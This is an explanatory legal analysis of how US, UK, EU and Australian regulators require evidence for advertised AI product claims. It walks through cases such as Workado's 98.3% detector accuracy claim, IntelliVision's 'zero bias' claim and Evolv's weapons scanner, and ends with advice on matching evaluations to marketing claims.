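The SEC has an easier task than private investors. It does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money, and it can demand a company's records before suing. Some of the provisions it enforces require only negligence. In March 2024 it used such provisions against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, in what *AI Washing Is the New Greenwashing* (Ho, 2026) calls the SEC's first two AI-washing cases. It did so again in January 2025 against the restaurant technology company Presto Automation. All three companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

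Criminal prosecutors face the heaviest burden because they must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million from investors.

| Company | The claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' own data to choose investments | It had not built that capability | $225,000 penalty |
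| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help, and for a time the speech technology belonged to another company | SEC order without a fine |
| Nate | Its AI completed online purchases without human help | Workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero | Criminal charges and an SEC suit against the founder |

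In these cases, the authorities only had to establish whether an AI system existed or who was doing the work, which they can usually learn from company records. They did not have to judge how good a system was. A claim such as "finds 95% of risky clauses" would be harder for the SEC to assess, because its staff would need to examine how the company had tested the product.

The SEC is preparing for more technical cases. Pao and colleagues report that its new unit for cyber and emerging technologies is examining whether companies describe their AI accurately. SEC examiners, who inspect investment advisers and other financial firms, also made claims about AI capabilities a priority for 2026.

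## What evidence a seller must hold before making a claim

Under the FTC's rule of prior substantiation, a seller that makes an objective claim also implies that it already has a reasonable basis for it. A seller without that basis deceives buyers on that point, even if the claim itself proves true. The FTC can therefore win a case against an advertiser without proving that the claim was false or that the advertiser knew this or was reckless, whereas investors suing over a company's statement have to prove both.

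The Commission announced the rule in 1972, in a case about Pfizer's advertising for a sunburn treatment. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, the Commission warned that an unsupported claim would break the law even if the product worked as advertised.

In 1984 the FTC restated the rule in a policy statement attached to its Aspercreme decision. It reasoned that people would rely less on a claim if they knew the seller had no good grounds for believing it. The seller must have both held the evidence and relied on it, so a favourable study that nobody at the company had read would presumably not count.

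The Commission accepts that a company is unlikely to have evidence for an implied claim it does not think it is making, but it expects companies to notice the reasonable readings of their advertisements. The maker of the contract assistant may therefore need to compare the product with lawyers before it runs the line about lawyers' markings.

Suppose the maker advertises "finds 95% of risky clauses" in January, tests the assistant for the first time in June and measures 96%. The maker still broke the law in January, because it had no test to support the claim then. But the FTC may decide that suing over a true claim is a poor use of its time, or it may sue and seek a narrower order.

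Later evidence is more useful to a company that ran some tests before publishing the claim. If the maker had tried the assistant on 200 contracts and the FTC thought the sample too small, a later test on 5,000 contracts with the same result could show that the sample size made no practical difference.

A company can test its product once, whereas without the rule requiring evidence, every customer would have to test it or take the company's word. That is why a company can be liable even for a true claim if it had no evidence when it made the claim, though this may seem harsh.

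The FTC asks for this evidence privately, by letter or formal demand. In the 1970s it also sent public demands to whole industries, but it stopped in 1984 because these cost a lot and achieved little. Buyers therefore rarely learn that the agency has questioned a claim until its investigation is over.

### The six Pfizer factors

The FTC considers six factors, known as the Pfizer factors, when deciding how much evidence a seller needs for a "reasonable" basis: the type of claim, the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence experts in the field would expect.

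Imagine an AI system that summarises patient records for hospitals. Its maker advertises that the summaries include "every allergy and current medicine".

The type of claim calls for strong evidence. "Every" is absolute, and a doctor can check it only by reading the whole record, which is the work the system is supposed to save. The product is medical, and the FTC gives priority to health and safety. A false claim could have fatal consequences, since a doctor who sees no mention of a penicillin allergy may prescribe penicillin.

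True claims benefit buyers, which is a reason not to set the standard of evidence too high. A system that wrote reliable summaries would save doctors hours of reading, and hospitals would miss that benefit if an impossible standard kept its maker from telling them about it.

The cost of the evidence matters for the same reason. Two doctors could each read 500 records and list every allergy and medicine to compare with the summaries. At half an hour per record, they would work 500 hours in total, which would cost $75,000 at $150 an hour. A company that sells to hospitals can probably afford this.

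The sixth factor depends on who counts as an expert. An engineer might be satisfied with a high score on a public benchmark, while a doctor would probably want results on real records from several hospitals. The FTC relied on medical researchers in its case against a pomegranate juice company over its health claims, as Judge Srinivasan explained in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015). By the same approach, the doctors' view should count for more here, so the maker would need a test on real records, with doctors checking for omissions.

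An app might use AI to suggest "dinners you can cook in 30 minutes". The claim is specific, but any user can check it with a clock. The product is an everyday convenience, and a false claim usually results in a late meal. A true claim modestly benefits tired cooks. The company can gather evidence at little cost by asking ordinary people to cook a varied sample of the recipes and timing them. A cookery expert would be unlikely to ask for more evidence than that.

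If the company adds that the recipes are "safe for people with nut allergies", it would need much stronger evidence for that claim, even though the software is the same, because a mistake could kill someone.

The factors have no fixed weights, so a seller cannot calculate in advance how much evidence will satisfy the FTC. It also cannot count on a court to judge the experts differently. In the juice case, the company's experts disagreed with the FTC's about the need for clinical trials, and the judges declined to reweigh the testimony.

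### Claims that mention their own proof

The six factors apply mainly to efficacy claims, in which a seller promises a result without suggesting that anyone has proved it. In an establishment claim, the seller suggests that the result is scientifically proven, and the claim's wording determines what evidence the seller needs.

| Wording | What the FTC expects the seller to hold |
|---|---|
| "Finds risky clauses in leases" | A reasonable basis, judged by the six factors |
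| "Scientifically proven to find risky clauses" | Evidence that would convince experts in the field |
| "Found 95% of risky clauses in a test on 5,000 leases" | That test, with that result |

An advertisement can suggest scientific proof without using the word "proven". The juice company used medical symbols, mentioned medical journals and advertised how many millions of dollars it had spent on research. The Commission thought all of this made the company's claims look scientifically established. A chart in the style of a research paper could do the same for claims about an AI product.

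A company can mention a study without claiming proof if it gives readers enough detail to judge the research themselves. Adjectives such as "promising" or "preliminary" are not enough. The juice company had used them to describe some of its studies, but the Commission found that they did little to change the impression left by glowing descriptions of the results. The Commission suggested that plainly stating that the evidence was inconclusive might have been enough.

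FTC orders often require "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This usually means research that qualified people have carried out and assessed objectively, using methods "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". The agency has also used the phrase in orders about AI products, including one against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The standard is easier to apply in medicine, where researchers largely agree on how to run a trial, than in AI, where testing methods are still changing quickly.

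### How much testing the FTC can demand

POM Wonderful's advertisements claimed that its pomegranate juice and supplements had benefits for heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. By 2010 the company, its owners and an affiliate had spent more than $35 million on research.

In one study, ten patients with narrowed arteries drank the juice for a year and nine did not. A measure of plaque fell by up to 30% among those who drank it. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 people, later found no significant difference between juice and a placebo. POM kept advertising the 30% figure, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009, without mentioning the larger trials.

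POM advertised its juice for erectile dysfunction using a single-question test whose result narrowly missed statistical significance. It left out a validated 15-question test that showed no significant benefit. An AI company would do something similar if it ran two benchmarks and published only the more favorable result.

In 2013 the FTC found that 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items were false or misleading. It barred the company from claiming that a product treats or prevents any disease without at least two randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to the product or to a comparison group.

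The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the finding of deception and agreed that the FTC could require one trial. But it held that requiring two for every disease claim violated the First Amendment, because the agency had not shown a reasonable fit between that rule and its aim of preventing deception. Srinivasan pointed out that the rule would bar an unqualified claim from advertisements even if one large, excellent trial and a wealth of other research supported it. The FTC's own experts had also said that one trial could be enough for the prostate and erectile claims.

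POM objected that randomised trials are expensive. The court answered that a company unable to afford one can make a weaker claim and clearly disclose the limits of its research.

The FTC did not have to show that POM's president, Matthew Tupper, knew the advertisements were misleading, because it sought an order to stop them, not money. The order bound him personally, although he said one of the owners had the final say on advertising.

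The decision probably leaves the FTC free to require a sound test before an AI company makes an accuracy claim. An order requiring two independent tests for every claim, however good the first was, would be harder to defend. But a second test of a contract assistant costs far less than a second clinical trial, so the court's concern about expense would matter less.

A randomised trial would be the wrong test for many AI claims. To find out whether a contract-review assistant catches 95% of risky clauses, its maker needs contracts in which lawyers have already marked those clauses, but no comparison group. A claim that the assistant "cuts review time in half" is about cause and effect, so the maker would need to compare lawyers who use it with similar lawyers who do not.

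### What customers and competitors have to prove

In California, some prosecutors can demand a seller's evidence for a claim, but if they go to court, they must prove the claim false or misleading, just as customers must. The California Court of Appeal thought that letting only a few officials demand evidence protected advertisers from harassment. If a seller fails to support a claim, those officials can also warn the public about it.

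The California judges believed that the FTC, too, has to prove that a claim is actually false or misleading. That is right only if "misleading" includes a claim without adequate support. POM lost largely because its studies were too weak to support its claims, and the FTC did not have to prove that pomegranate juice does nothing for the heart.

The California Court of Appeal ruled that only government officials can demand an advertiser's evidence, and federal judges were still citing that ruling in 2025. Most of the states discussed in LexBlog's *Long Live the King Bio* (2017) have a similar rule.

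Showing that the seller's evidence is bad may not help a customer who sues. *Consumer Fraud Class Actions* (Bloomberg Law, 2013) describes a suit against Bayer in which the National Advertising Division had found the company's supporting study unreliable. A federal court in New Jersey held that this finding was not enough to allege that the advertising was false. The holding is logical, because a poor study leaves a claim unproven without disproving it, but it means the customer may have to pay for the research the seller should have done.

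If an advertisement mentions tests, the seller must identify them in a Lanham Act case, and a competitor can win by proving that they do not support the claim. Changing "finds 95% of risky clauses" to "tests show it finds 95% of risky clauses" would therefore make the claim by the contract assistant's maker more persuasive but also easier for a rival to challenge.

If the advertisement does not mention tests, a competitor generally has to prove the claim itself false. The Third Circuit made an exception in a 2002 case about a heartburn medicine, but it covers only claims with no support at all, so it may not apply to a seller with one weak test.

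A competitor that lacks the evidence to sue can complain to the National Advertising Division, which expects advertisers to support their claims. BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* explains that the division only issues recommendations and does not award the competitor money. But for an AI company that doubts a rival's accuracy figure, a complaint may be the only practical way to make the rival produce its test results.

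### Britain

Britain's advertising code, much like the FTC, requires marketers to hold documentary evidence that proves an objective claim before they publish it. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which applies the code on behalf of the advertising industry, can treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. Customers and competitors can complain to the ASA without testing the product themselves. The ASA cannot fine advertisers, but it can tell them to withdraw an advertisement.

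In 2026 the ASA ruled against a phone app called "Blood pressure". The app's name and the images in its advertisement implied that it could measure blood pressure and heart rate, but the seller provided no evidence that it could. In a similar case, the seller admitted that its app only let people record readings from other devices. The ASA found both advertisements unsubstantiated and misleading. In a California court, a customer suing the first seller would have needed their own evidence that the claim was false, while a customer suing the second could have used the seller's admission.

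Neither case involved a claim about AI. ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* mentions a ruling against an advertisement for an AI product, without naming the advertiser. The advertisement made medical claims without the necessary authorisation and discouraged essential treatment. Those faults would have been serious no matter how accurate the product was, so the ruling does little to help a company decide how much accuracy testing it needs.

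The guidance warns, for example, that an advertisement claiming an AI diet assistant can work out the nutrients in a meal from a photograph could be misleading if the seller has no evidence of the assistant's accuracy. ASA's *AI as a marketing term* adds that a marketer cannot excuse a product that fails to work as promised by blaming an outside developer or by saying it doesn't know how to test the technology. This matters because many companies build their products on another company's AI model. If the contract assistant's maker did so, it would still need evidence about the assistant itself.

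### The European Union

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive deals with evidence mainly by giving powers to courts and authorities. Article 12 requires member states to let these bodies demand that a trader prove a factual claim where this seems appropriate, taking the trader's legitimate interests into account. If the trader provides no evidence or too little, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate.

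Article 12 does not say that the evidence must predate the advertisement. A company that published its 95% figure in January and first tested it in June could therefore presumably rely on the June result, though that result would not excuse it in the United States. However, a European judge can demand proof in a suit brought by a competitor or consumer group, if national law allows such suits. A Californian customer has no comparable way to make the seller prove its claim.

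In June 2025, France's consumer protection agency gave Tesla's French subsidiary four months to stop several deceptive practices, including claiming that its cars could fully drive themselves. This administrative order did not set a general standard for how much testing an AI claim needs.

### Australia

Australian law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, whatever the company intended. Customers, competitors and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can sue. They generally have to prove that a claim about what a product does now is misleading, and the company's lack of evidence for the claim is not enough by itself. The ACCC can send a company a substantiation notice, which gives it 21 days to produce material that could support its claim. The company does not have to prove the claim in its reply, but the reply can help the ACCC decide whether to sue.

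Australia is stricter about claims about the future. A company must have reasonable grounds for them, and a court will assume it had none unless the company produces some evidence that it did. If the contract assistant's maker promised handwriting support by spring and missed the date, it would need something like an engineering schedule to show that the promise was reasonable when made.

A case about the hotel comparison site Trivago shows what it can take to prove that a claim about software is misleading. Trivago advertised that its site would help people find the cheapest room rates, though it did not market its ranking algorithm as AI. Experts who examined the algorithm for the case found that it gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago. The top offer was not the cheapest in about two-thirds of listings.

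The Federal Court of Australia ruled against Trivago in January 2020 and ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in 2022. A traveller could have found a cheaper room with a single search but could not have examined Trivago's algorithm.

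## What enforcement over AI claims has punished

In most AI cases brought by American regulators, the seller had advertised a specific number, an absolute claim or a promised income, and had either no evidence for it or evidence for a different claim. The regulators have rarely needed experts to analyze an algorithm, unlike the Australian court in the Trivago case.

The FTC filed thirteen AI-washing cases between 2024 and May 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's alert *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Many ended in consent orders, settlements that bind a company to stated conduct, usually without an admission or a court ruling on the law. Most of what follows is therefore FTC allegations that no judge has tested.

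### An accuracy figure borrowed from students

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Its website claimed that the tool could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or a chatbot had written something, and named ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard among the chatbots. For a time the company charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers who wanted to know whether their text would pass as human.

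Workado had not built the model behind the tool. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and called it an "academic detector". They also tested it on several kinds of text and published the results.

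Workado took its 98.3% from the results for academic text. On other kinds of text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of AI-written passages. Workado never tested the tool on marketing copy or text from the other chatbots it named.

The company therefore had a real test result, but for a use few of its customers had in mind. The maker of the contract assistant would make the same mistake if it measured 95% on standard apartment leases and advertised that figure to firms that sign software licences. Workado's position was worse, because the figures that undercut its claim were published alongside the one it used.

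The FTC was careless in reporting the tool's accuracy. Its April 2025 announcement gave the accuracy on general-purpose text as 53%, which is actually the share of AI-written text that the model caught. One FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Accuracy also counts the human-written text that the model correctly left unflagged, and on that measure the best result was 74.5%. Workado's claim was badly wrong either way, but the FTC should have reported the right figure.

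Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, it may not make claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has evidence that experts would accept. It must also keep:

- the data it used for testing, and a record of where the data came from;
- a record of how it kept training data out of the test;
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suited the product's expected uses;
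- any results or complaints that cast doubt on the claim.

The list binds only Workado, but other sellers could use it as a guide to the documentation they should have before publishing an accuracy figure. The third item is the one that would have prevented the 98.3% claim.

Workado also had to email its subscribers that the FTC said it lacked proof for its claims, but it did not have to pay anything. Two campaign groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make the company submit its detector to independent testing, and the second group also wanted the results posted on Workado's website. The FTC declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were enough. Only the FTC has a right to see that evidence, so future customers will have to trust that a good test exists.

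### "Zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to manufacturers, including its own parent company, which built it into home security systems that unlock when they recognise a face. Between late 2018 and early 2024 IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias", which it attributed to training on millions of faces. It also told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market, and said that a photograph or video could not fool it.

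IntelliVision had sent its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests facial recognition software and publishes the results. The FTC pointed out in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* that NIST had found different error rates for people of different sexes and regions of birth. IntelliVision was not in the top 100 on one measure, how often the software fails to match two pictures of the same person.

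The training claim was wrong too. IntelliVision had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those pictures. Developers commonly enlarge a dataset this way, and it can improve a model, but it doesn't increase the number of people in the dataset. If the contract assistant's maker changed the names and dates in 50,000 contracts until it had a million files, "trained on a million contracts" would mislead buyers for the same reason.

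The bias claim was harder to judge, because people disagree about what makes a system unbiased. Some say it must make mistakes equally often for every group. Others consider whether its developers meant to discriminate, or how hard they tried to avoid disparities. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that he was not voting to set a definition of bias. IntelliVision had used the word without explaining it, so in his view it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

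This was one commissioner's explanation, though he now chairs the agency. It applies the 1983 policy's rule on words with two reasonable meanings. "Fair", "safe" and "unbiased" each have several reasonable meanings, and a seller who doesn't choose one may need evidence for all of them. A seller can reduce that burden by making a specific claim, such as "error rates within one percentage point for men and women in NIST's test", if it is true.

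The final order, which the FTC approved 5–0, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or how it performs for different groups. The company must have competent and reliable testing to support any claim about accuracy, bias or resistance to fake pictures.

### A weapons scanner and its "independent" test

Evolv makes a walk-through scanner called Express, which uses electromagnetic fields and AI to screen for weapons. By late 2024 it was in more than 800 American schools. Evolv advertised that people could walk through without emptying their pockets or taking off their backpacks. The FTC alleged that the company also claimed Express would detect all weapons, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%.

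In October 2022 someone brought a seven-inch knife through an Express scanner into a school and stabbed a student. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If half of harmless visitors set off the alarm, staff at a school with 1,000 pupils have to stop about 500 of them every morning, and it is hard to do that with 70% less labour.

Evolv might have been able to support some of these claims one at a time. The system finds more weapons on a sensitive setting and lets people walk through with laptops and water bottles on a relaxed one. The advertisements promised both at once, so the company needed evidence that a single setting delivered both. In 2023 it introduced a setting meant to find more knives, but warned customers that the system would still miss some knives and raise more false alarms, and that they might need more staff. The company also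 suggested conveyor belts for harmless items, which made the system more like the metal detectors it was supposed to replace.

The FTC brought a second charge over a test that Evolv cited as proof. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at a university in Mississippi, had tested Express at an Ohio stadium in 2021. Evolv called the center "fully independent". Ferguson's (2024) concurring statement summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences.

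Evolv published a 25-page version of the report in which its Express scanner did fairly well. NBC Chicago reports that a 52-page version became public only because someone released it by mistake in response to a records request. The longer version showed that the scanner found most guns but only 58% of knives. A school that read the short version had no way of knowing about the long one, and had less reason to ask because the report was described as "independent".

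The settlement took effect as a court order on December 5, 2024, again without an admission. Evolv must have adequate evidence for any claim about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results, including claims made through a product name or a picture. Under the terms described in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), it also had to let schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools did not qualify if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more scanners after using their first ones for over 45 days. Presumably the FTC thought these schools knew the scanners well enough to judge them.

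Evolv paid no money and stressed this in its response, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. The company also said that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its Express scanner. That description favors Evolv, since the case was about missed knives, but the FTC did not allege that the scanner was useless.

### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals AI tools that write clinical documentation, such as summaries of a patient's condition. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same figure.

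In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces under the state's consumer protection law and said the figures were "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reports. The settlement, which Texas calls an assurance of voluntary compliance, included no civil penalty, although state law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

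Of the accuracy cases, this one is the weakest evidence that a claim was false, because Paxton alleged it only as "likely." The FTC could compare Workado's 98.3% with the students' other results, but Paxton's allegation included no competing error rate. An error rate this low is also hard to measure, since a tester would need to check an enormous number of summaries to find even a few severe errors.

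The word "severe" matters as much as the number, because someone has to decide which hallucinations qualify. If the company counts only errors that would have changed a patient's treatment, a summary could contain several invented details without adding to the rate. A doctor who reads "less than one in 100,000" will probably think the summaries are almost never wrong.

### Products that weren't there

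Cox Media Group, a large American media company, sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. It told them that AI would pick up conversations near phones, televisions and smart speakers, identify people in a chosen area who were about to buy something, and show them advertisements. A roofer, for example, could supposedly reach everyone within ten miles who had just complained about a leak.

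The FTC alleged that Cox and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup, without listening to anyone. The lists also did not match the areas customers had paid for, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

The companies had also said that consumers had agreed to the listening. The FTC answered that clicking through compulsory terms of service is not consent to voice recording at home, and that Active Listening would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised.

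The FTC announced the settlements in May 2026 and the final orders on August 27. Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, for a total of $930,000 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms*, 2026). The FTC said it would use the money to compensate Cox's customers.

Other cases concerned income that customers were promised but did not receive. Air AI sold "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff, along with coaching for people who wanted to build a business on it. The FTC alleged that the company told buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days, and that it did not honour its refund promises. Customers lost about $19 million, according to CFO Dive. The 2026 settlement bans Air AI and its owners from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, but they will pay only $50,000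 because they cannot afford more.

FBA Machine and its owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, guaranteed that customers would make money from online shops run with AI-powered software. The FTC said customers lost more than $15 million. DiResta reports a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended under a settlement, and a permanent ban on selling business opportunities.

| Company | What it advertised | Outcome |
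|---|---|---|
| Ascent Ecom | Its use of AI would let customers earn passive income from online shops | FTC suit, announced in September 2024 |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Customers could make millions from an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire"; training cost almost $2,000 and ready-made shops tens of thousands | Ban on selling business opportunities; the company and its owner must hand over assets for refunds |
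| Click Profit | An "AI-powered system" would earn customers thousands of dollars a month | Judgments of more than $20 million |
| accessiBe | Its AI tool could make a website meet accessibility guidelines | $1 million settlement |

Click Profit's customers earned far less than such promises suggested. After hosting fees, a fifth earned nothing and another third earned less than $2,500, according to Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's “Operation AI Comply” Continues Under New Administration* (2025). The FTC describes Ecommerce Empire Builders in much the same terms.

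Apart from accessiBe, the companies in the table were selling an old kind of scheme and gave AI as the reason it would work this time. The FTC could have brought nearly the same cases over shops run by "proprietary software" or "a team of experts". These cases offer little guidance to a company that has a working AI product and wants to know how strongly it may praise that product.

### Why the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr

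Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that used to include a function for writing customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that a user could type in very little and get a review full of specific details unrelated to the input. Some subscribers had produced thousands of reviews.

The FTC alleged that Rytr gave users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive shoppers, a legal phrase for supplying the tools for someone else's deception, and that offering its review-generating service was unfair in itself. It did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what its product could do. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service for generating reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented.

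By the summer of 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr without a request from the company. It had set aside an order without a request only once or twice in the previous two decades, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

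The Commission now held that its own complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. Nobody had alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing material, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know that its users would break the law. The Commission reasoned that an order without a violation did not benefit the public and discouraged companies from building useful tools. It quoted Ferguson's dissent, in which he objected to treating a tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

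The principle is sound for most AI products. A landlord might use the contract assistant to find out which unfair clauses it misses, but few people would call its maker deceptive for that. The principle fits Rytr less well, because the software itself supplied invented details about products, which make a review false whoever posts it. But a user could correct a draft before posting it, and the ban covered honest reviews as well as fake ones.

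The FTC still uses the theory. Five months later, it charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with supplying the means of deception, for giving Cox the sales pitches and marketing materials that misled its customers. DLA Piper regards this as the doctrine's traditional use, and the December order had endorsed that use. If the contract assistant's maker gave resellers a brochure with the untested 95% figure, it could be liable for what they told their customers.

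In the same order, the Commission said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive people about what their generative AI can do. Workado's order, final since August 2025, remains in force. So a company that sells a tool for writing reviews has less to fear from the FTC than it did in 2024, but if it advertises that the reviews are "undetectable", it still needs evidence that they are.

### Why so little money changes hands

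Workado, IntelliVision, Evolv and Pieces all settled cases over their accuracy claims, and none had to pay a fine or refund customers, partly because of a Supreme Court decision in a payday loan case.

For decades the FTC went straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act and asked judges to make companies return what they had earned by deception. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the section did not allow this. Ferguson explains that the Court found two limits in the text. Section 13(b) provides for an "injunction", which is an order to do something or stop doing it, and so excludes repayment. It also applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so it does not cover conduct that is entirely in the past.

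Suppose the contract assistant's maker uses its untested 95% claim to sell 2,000 subscriptions at $30 a month. After a year it has taken in $720,000, and the FTC sues under section 13(b). The judge can forbid the claim but cannot order the company to return any of the money. To get that, the FTC would first have to win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then file a second case in federal court. The process is shorter if the company has also broken one of the agency's specific rules, such as those on business opportunities and telemarketing, which helps explain why the largest judgments are in the earnings cases.

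A company can still agree to pay, as Cox did. DLA Piper notes that the FTC had limited means of obtaining that money without a settlement, because it had alleged only a violation of the FTC Act. Knowing this presumably gives a company more leverage in negotiations.

The schools' right to cancel their Evolv contracts was meant to get around the problem, and it divided the Commission. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the rest of the case but objected that the FTC could not obtain this remedy under section 13(b). Ferguson thought it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority but lawful, because it affected only future payments. He argued that holding schools to contracts Evolv had won by deception was a continuing violation that a judge could stop. A school that had signed for four years at $20,000 a year and cancelled halfway through would save $40,000 but not recover the $40,000 it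 had already spent.

Large judgments can also be misleading, because customers can infer almost nothing from them about their likely refund. The Air AI settlement set a judgment of $18 million, roughly what the company took from its customers, but suspended all but the $50,000 it could pay. Suspending the rest is sensible if the money is really gone, and such settlements usually make the full amount due if the defendants are found to have hidden assets.

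The main threat in a consent order is the penalty for violating it. Once an administrative order is final, each violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, according to the FTC's 2025 figure, and Workado's order lasts at least 20 years. A company that has never dealt with the FTC faces no such penalty under Section 5 alone for a first misleading accuracy claim.

A consent order does not establish what the law is for other companies. It records the terms one company accepted, often to avoid the cost of litigation, and a court does not have to follow it. The FTC can also change its mind, as it did with Rytr. Lawyers study these orders closely because the FTC's AI cases had produced hardly anything else, as TechFreedom observed in March 2026.

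### Who the FTC has charged

Most of the companies on the list are small. DLA Piper does not name its thirteen cases, but they probably include Workado, IntelliVision, Evolv, Cox, Air AI, FBA Machine, Rytr, the four companies in the table, and DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". Of these twelve, Cox is a large corporation, IntelliVision belongs to a bigger group, and Evolv supplies thousands of sites. The other nine appear to be fairly small private companies. This count is rough because the FTC does not usually publish a company's revenue or staff numbers when it brings a case.

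Seven of the eight most recent cases in DLA Piper's count concerned claims made to businesses, though many of those buyers were shopkeepers and would-be entrepreneurs with no more technical knowledge than an ordinary consumer.

None of the twelve is a leading AI developer. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI and others, but it was about the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. A month later it had not led to a formal complaint. The agency's July 2026 draft on accuracy quotes slogans from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI but does not charge any of the three companies.

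The FTC has brought too few cases, and chooses them partly for how easily it can win, for them to show that the leading developers advertise honestly or that the FTC is afraid of them. "98.3% accuracy" is much easier to attack than "Meet your thinking partner", which a court might well call puffery. When a large developer publishes a figure, it usually comes from a benchmark the company has run, so the FTC would have to argue about what the benchmark measures. Such a company can also afford to fight, and the FTC might lose and be left with a ruling that constrains its later cases.

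Nearly all the cases concerned express claims. IntelliVision comes closest to an exception, because the case over "zero bias" depended on what buyers would understand by the phrase. "Robot lawyer" is another possible exception, since the name suggests that the software can do a lawyer's work. Evolv's description of its tester as "fully independent" was an express claim that omitted facts undermining it. No company on the list faced enforcement merely because its advertisements made a product seem reliable. The FTC's power to act on such an impression is well established in cases about cheese slices and pain-relief rubs, but the agency has hardly used that power on AI.

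In the two cases that depended most on measurement, Norwegian students had already published results that contradicted Workado's claims, and NIST had published results that contradicted IntelliVision's. Most AI products have no such outside test. If nobody has checked the contract assistant, the FTC can still ask its maker for evidence, but it first needs a reason to suspect that the 95% claim is wrong, and customers can rarely provide one.

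## Checking whether an evaluation supports the claim

The company that wants to advertise that its contract assistant "finds 95% of risky clauses" is best placed to find out whether this is true. It can run an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system does, how often it fails and under what conditions. It then has to check that the evaluation measured what the advertisement promises, because a company can have a real test result and still lack support for its claim, as Workado did.

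### Matching the test to the claim

The maker should first rewrite the claim so that a test could prove it wrong. "Finds 95% of risky clauses" leaves out which contracts the assistant reads, which version is on sale and who decides that a clause is risky. A measurable version would be: "At default settings, version 4 of the assistant flags at least 95% of the clauses that two commercial lawyers consider risky in the English-language leases and supplier contracts that small businesses upload."

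The maker should fill any gaps in the claim with what buyers will assume, even if a test it has already run fits a different reading. It can then compare the test with the claim point by point.

| Point to match | What buyers will assume | A test that would not match |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The assistant reads whole contracts | Staff cut out single clauses and asked about each one |
| Users | A shop owner uploads a phone photograph | Engineers uploaded clean text and tried again when an answer looked wrong |
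| Product version | The version on sale | A larger model that costs too much to sell |
| Settings | The defaults | Sensitivity turned up to the maximum |
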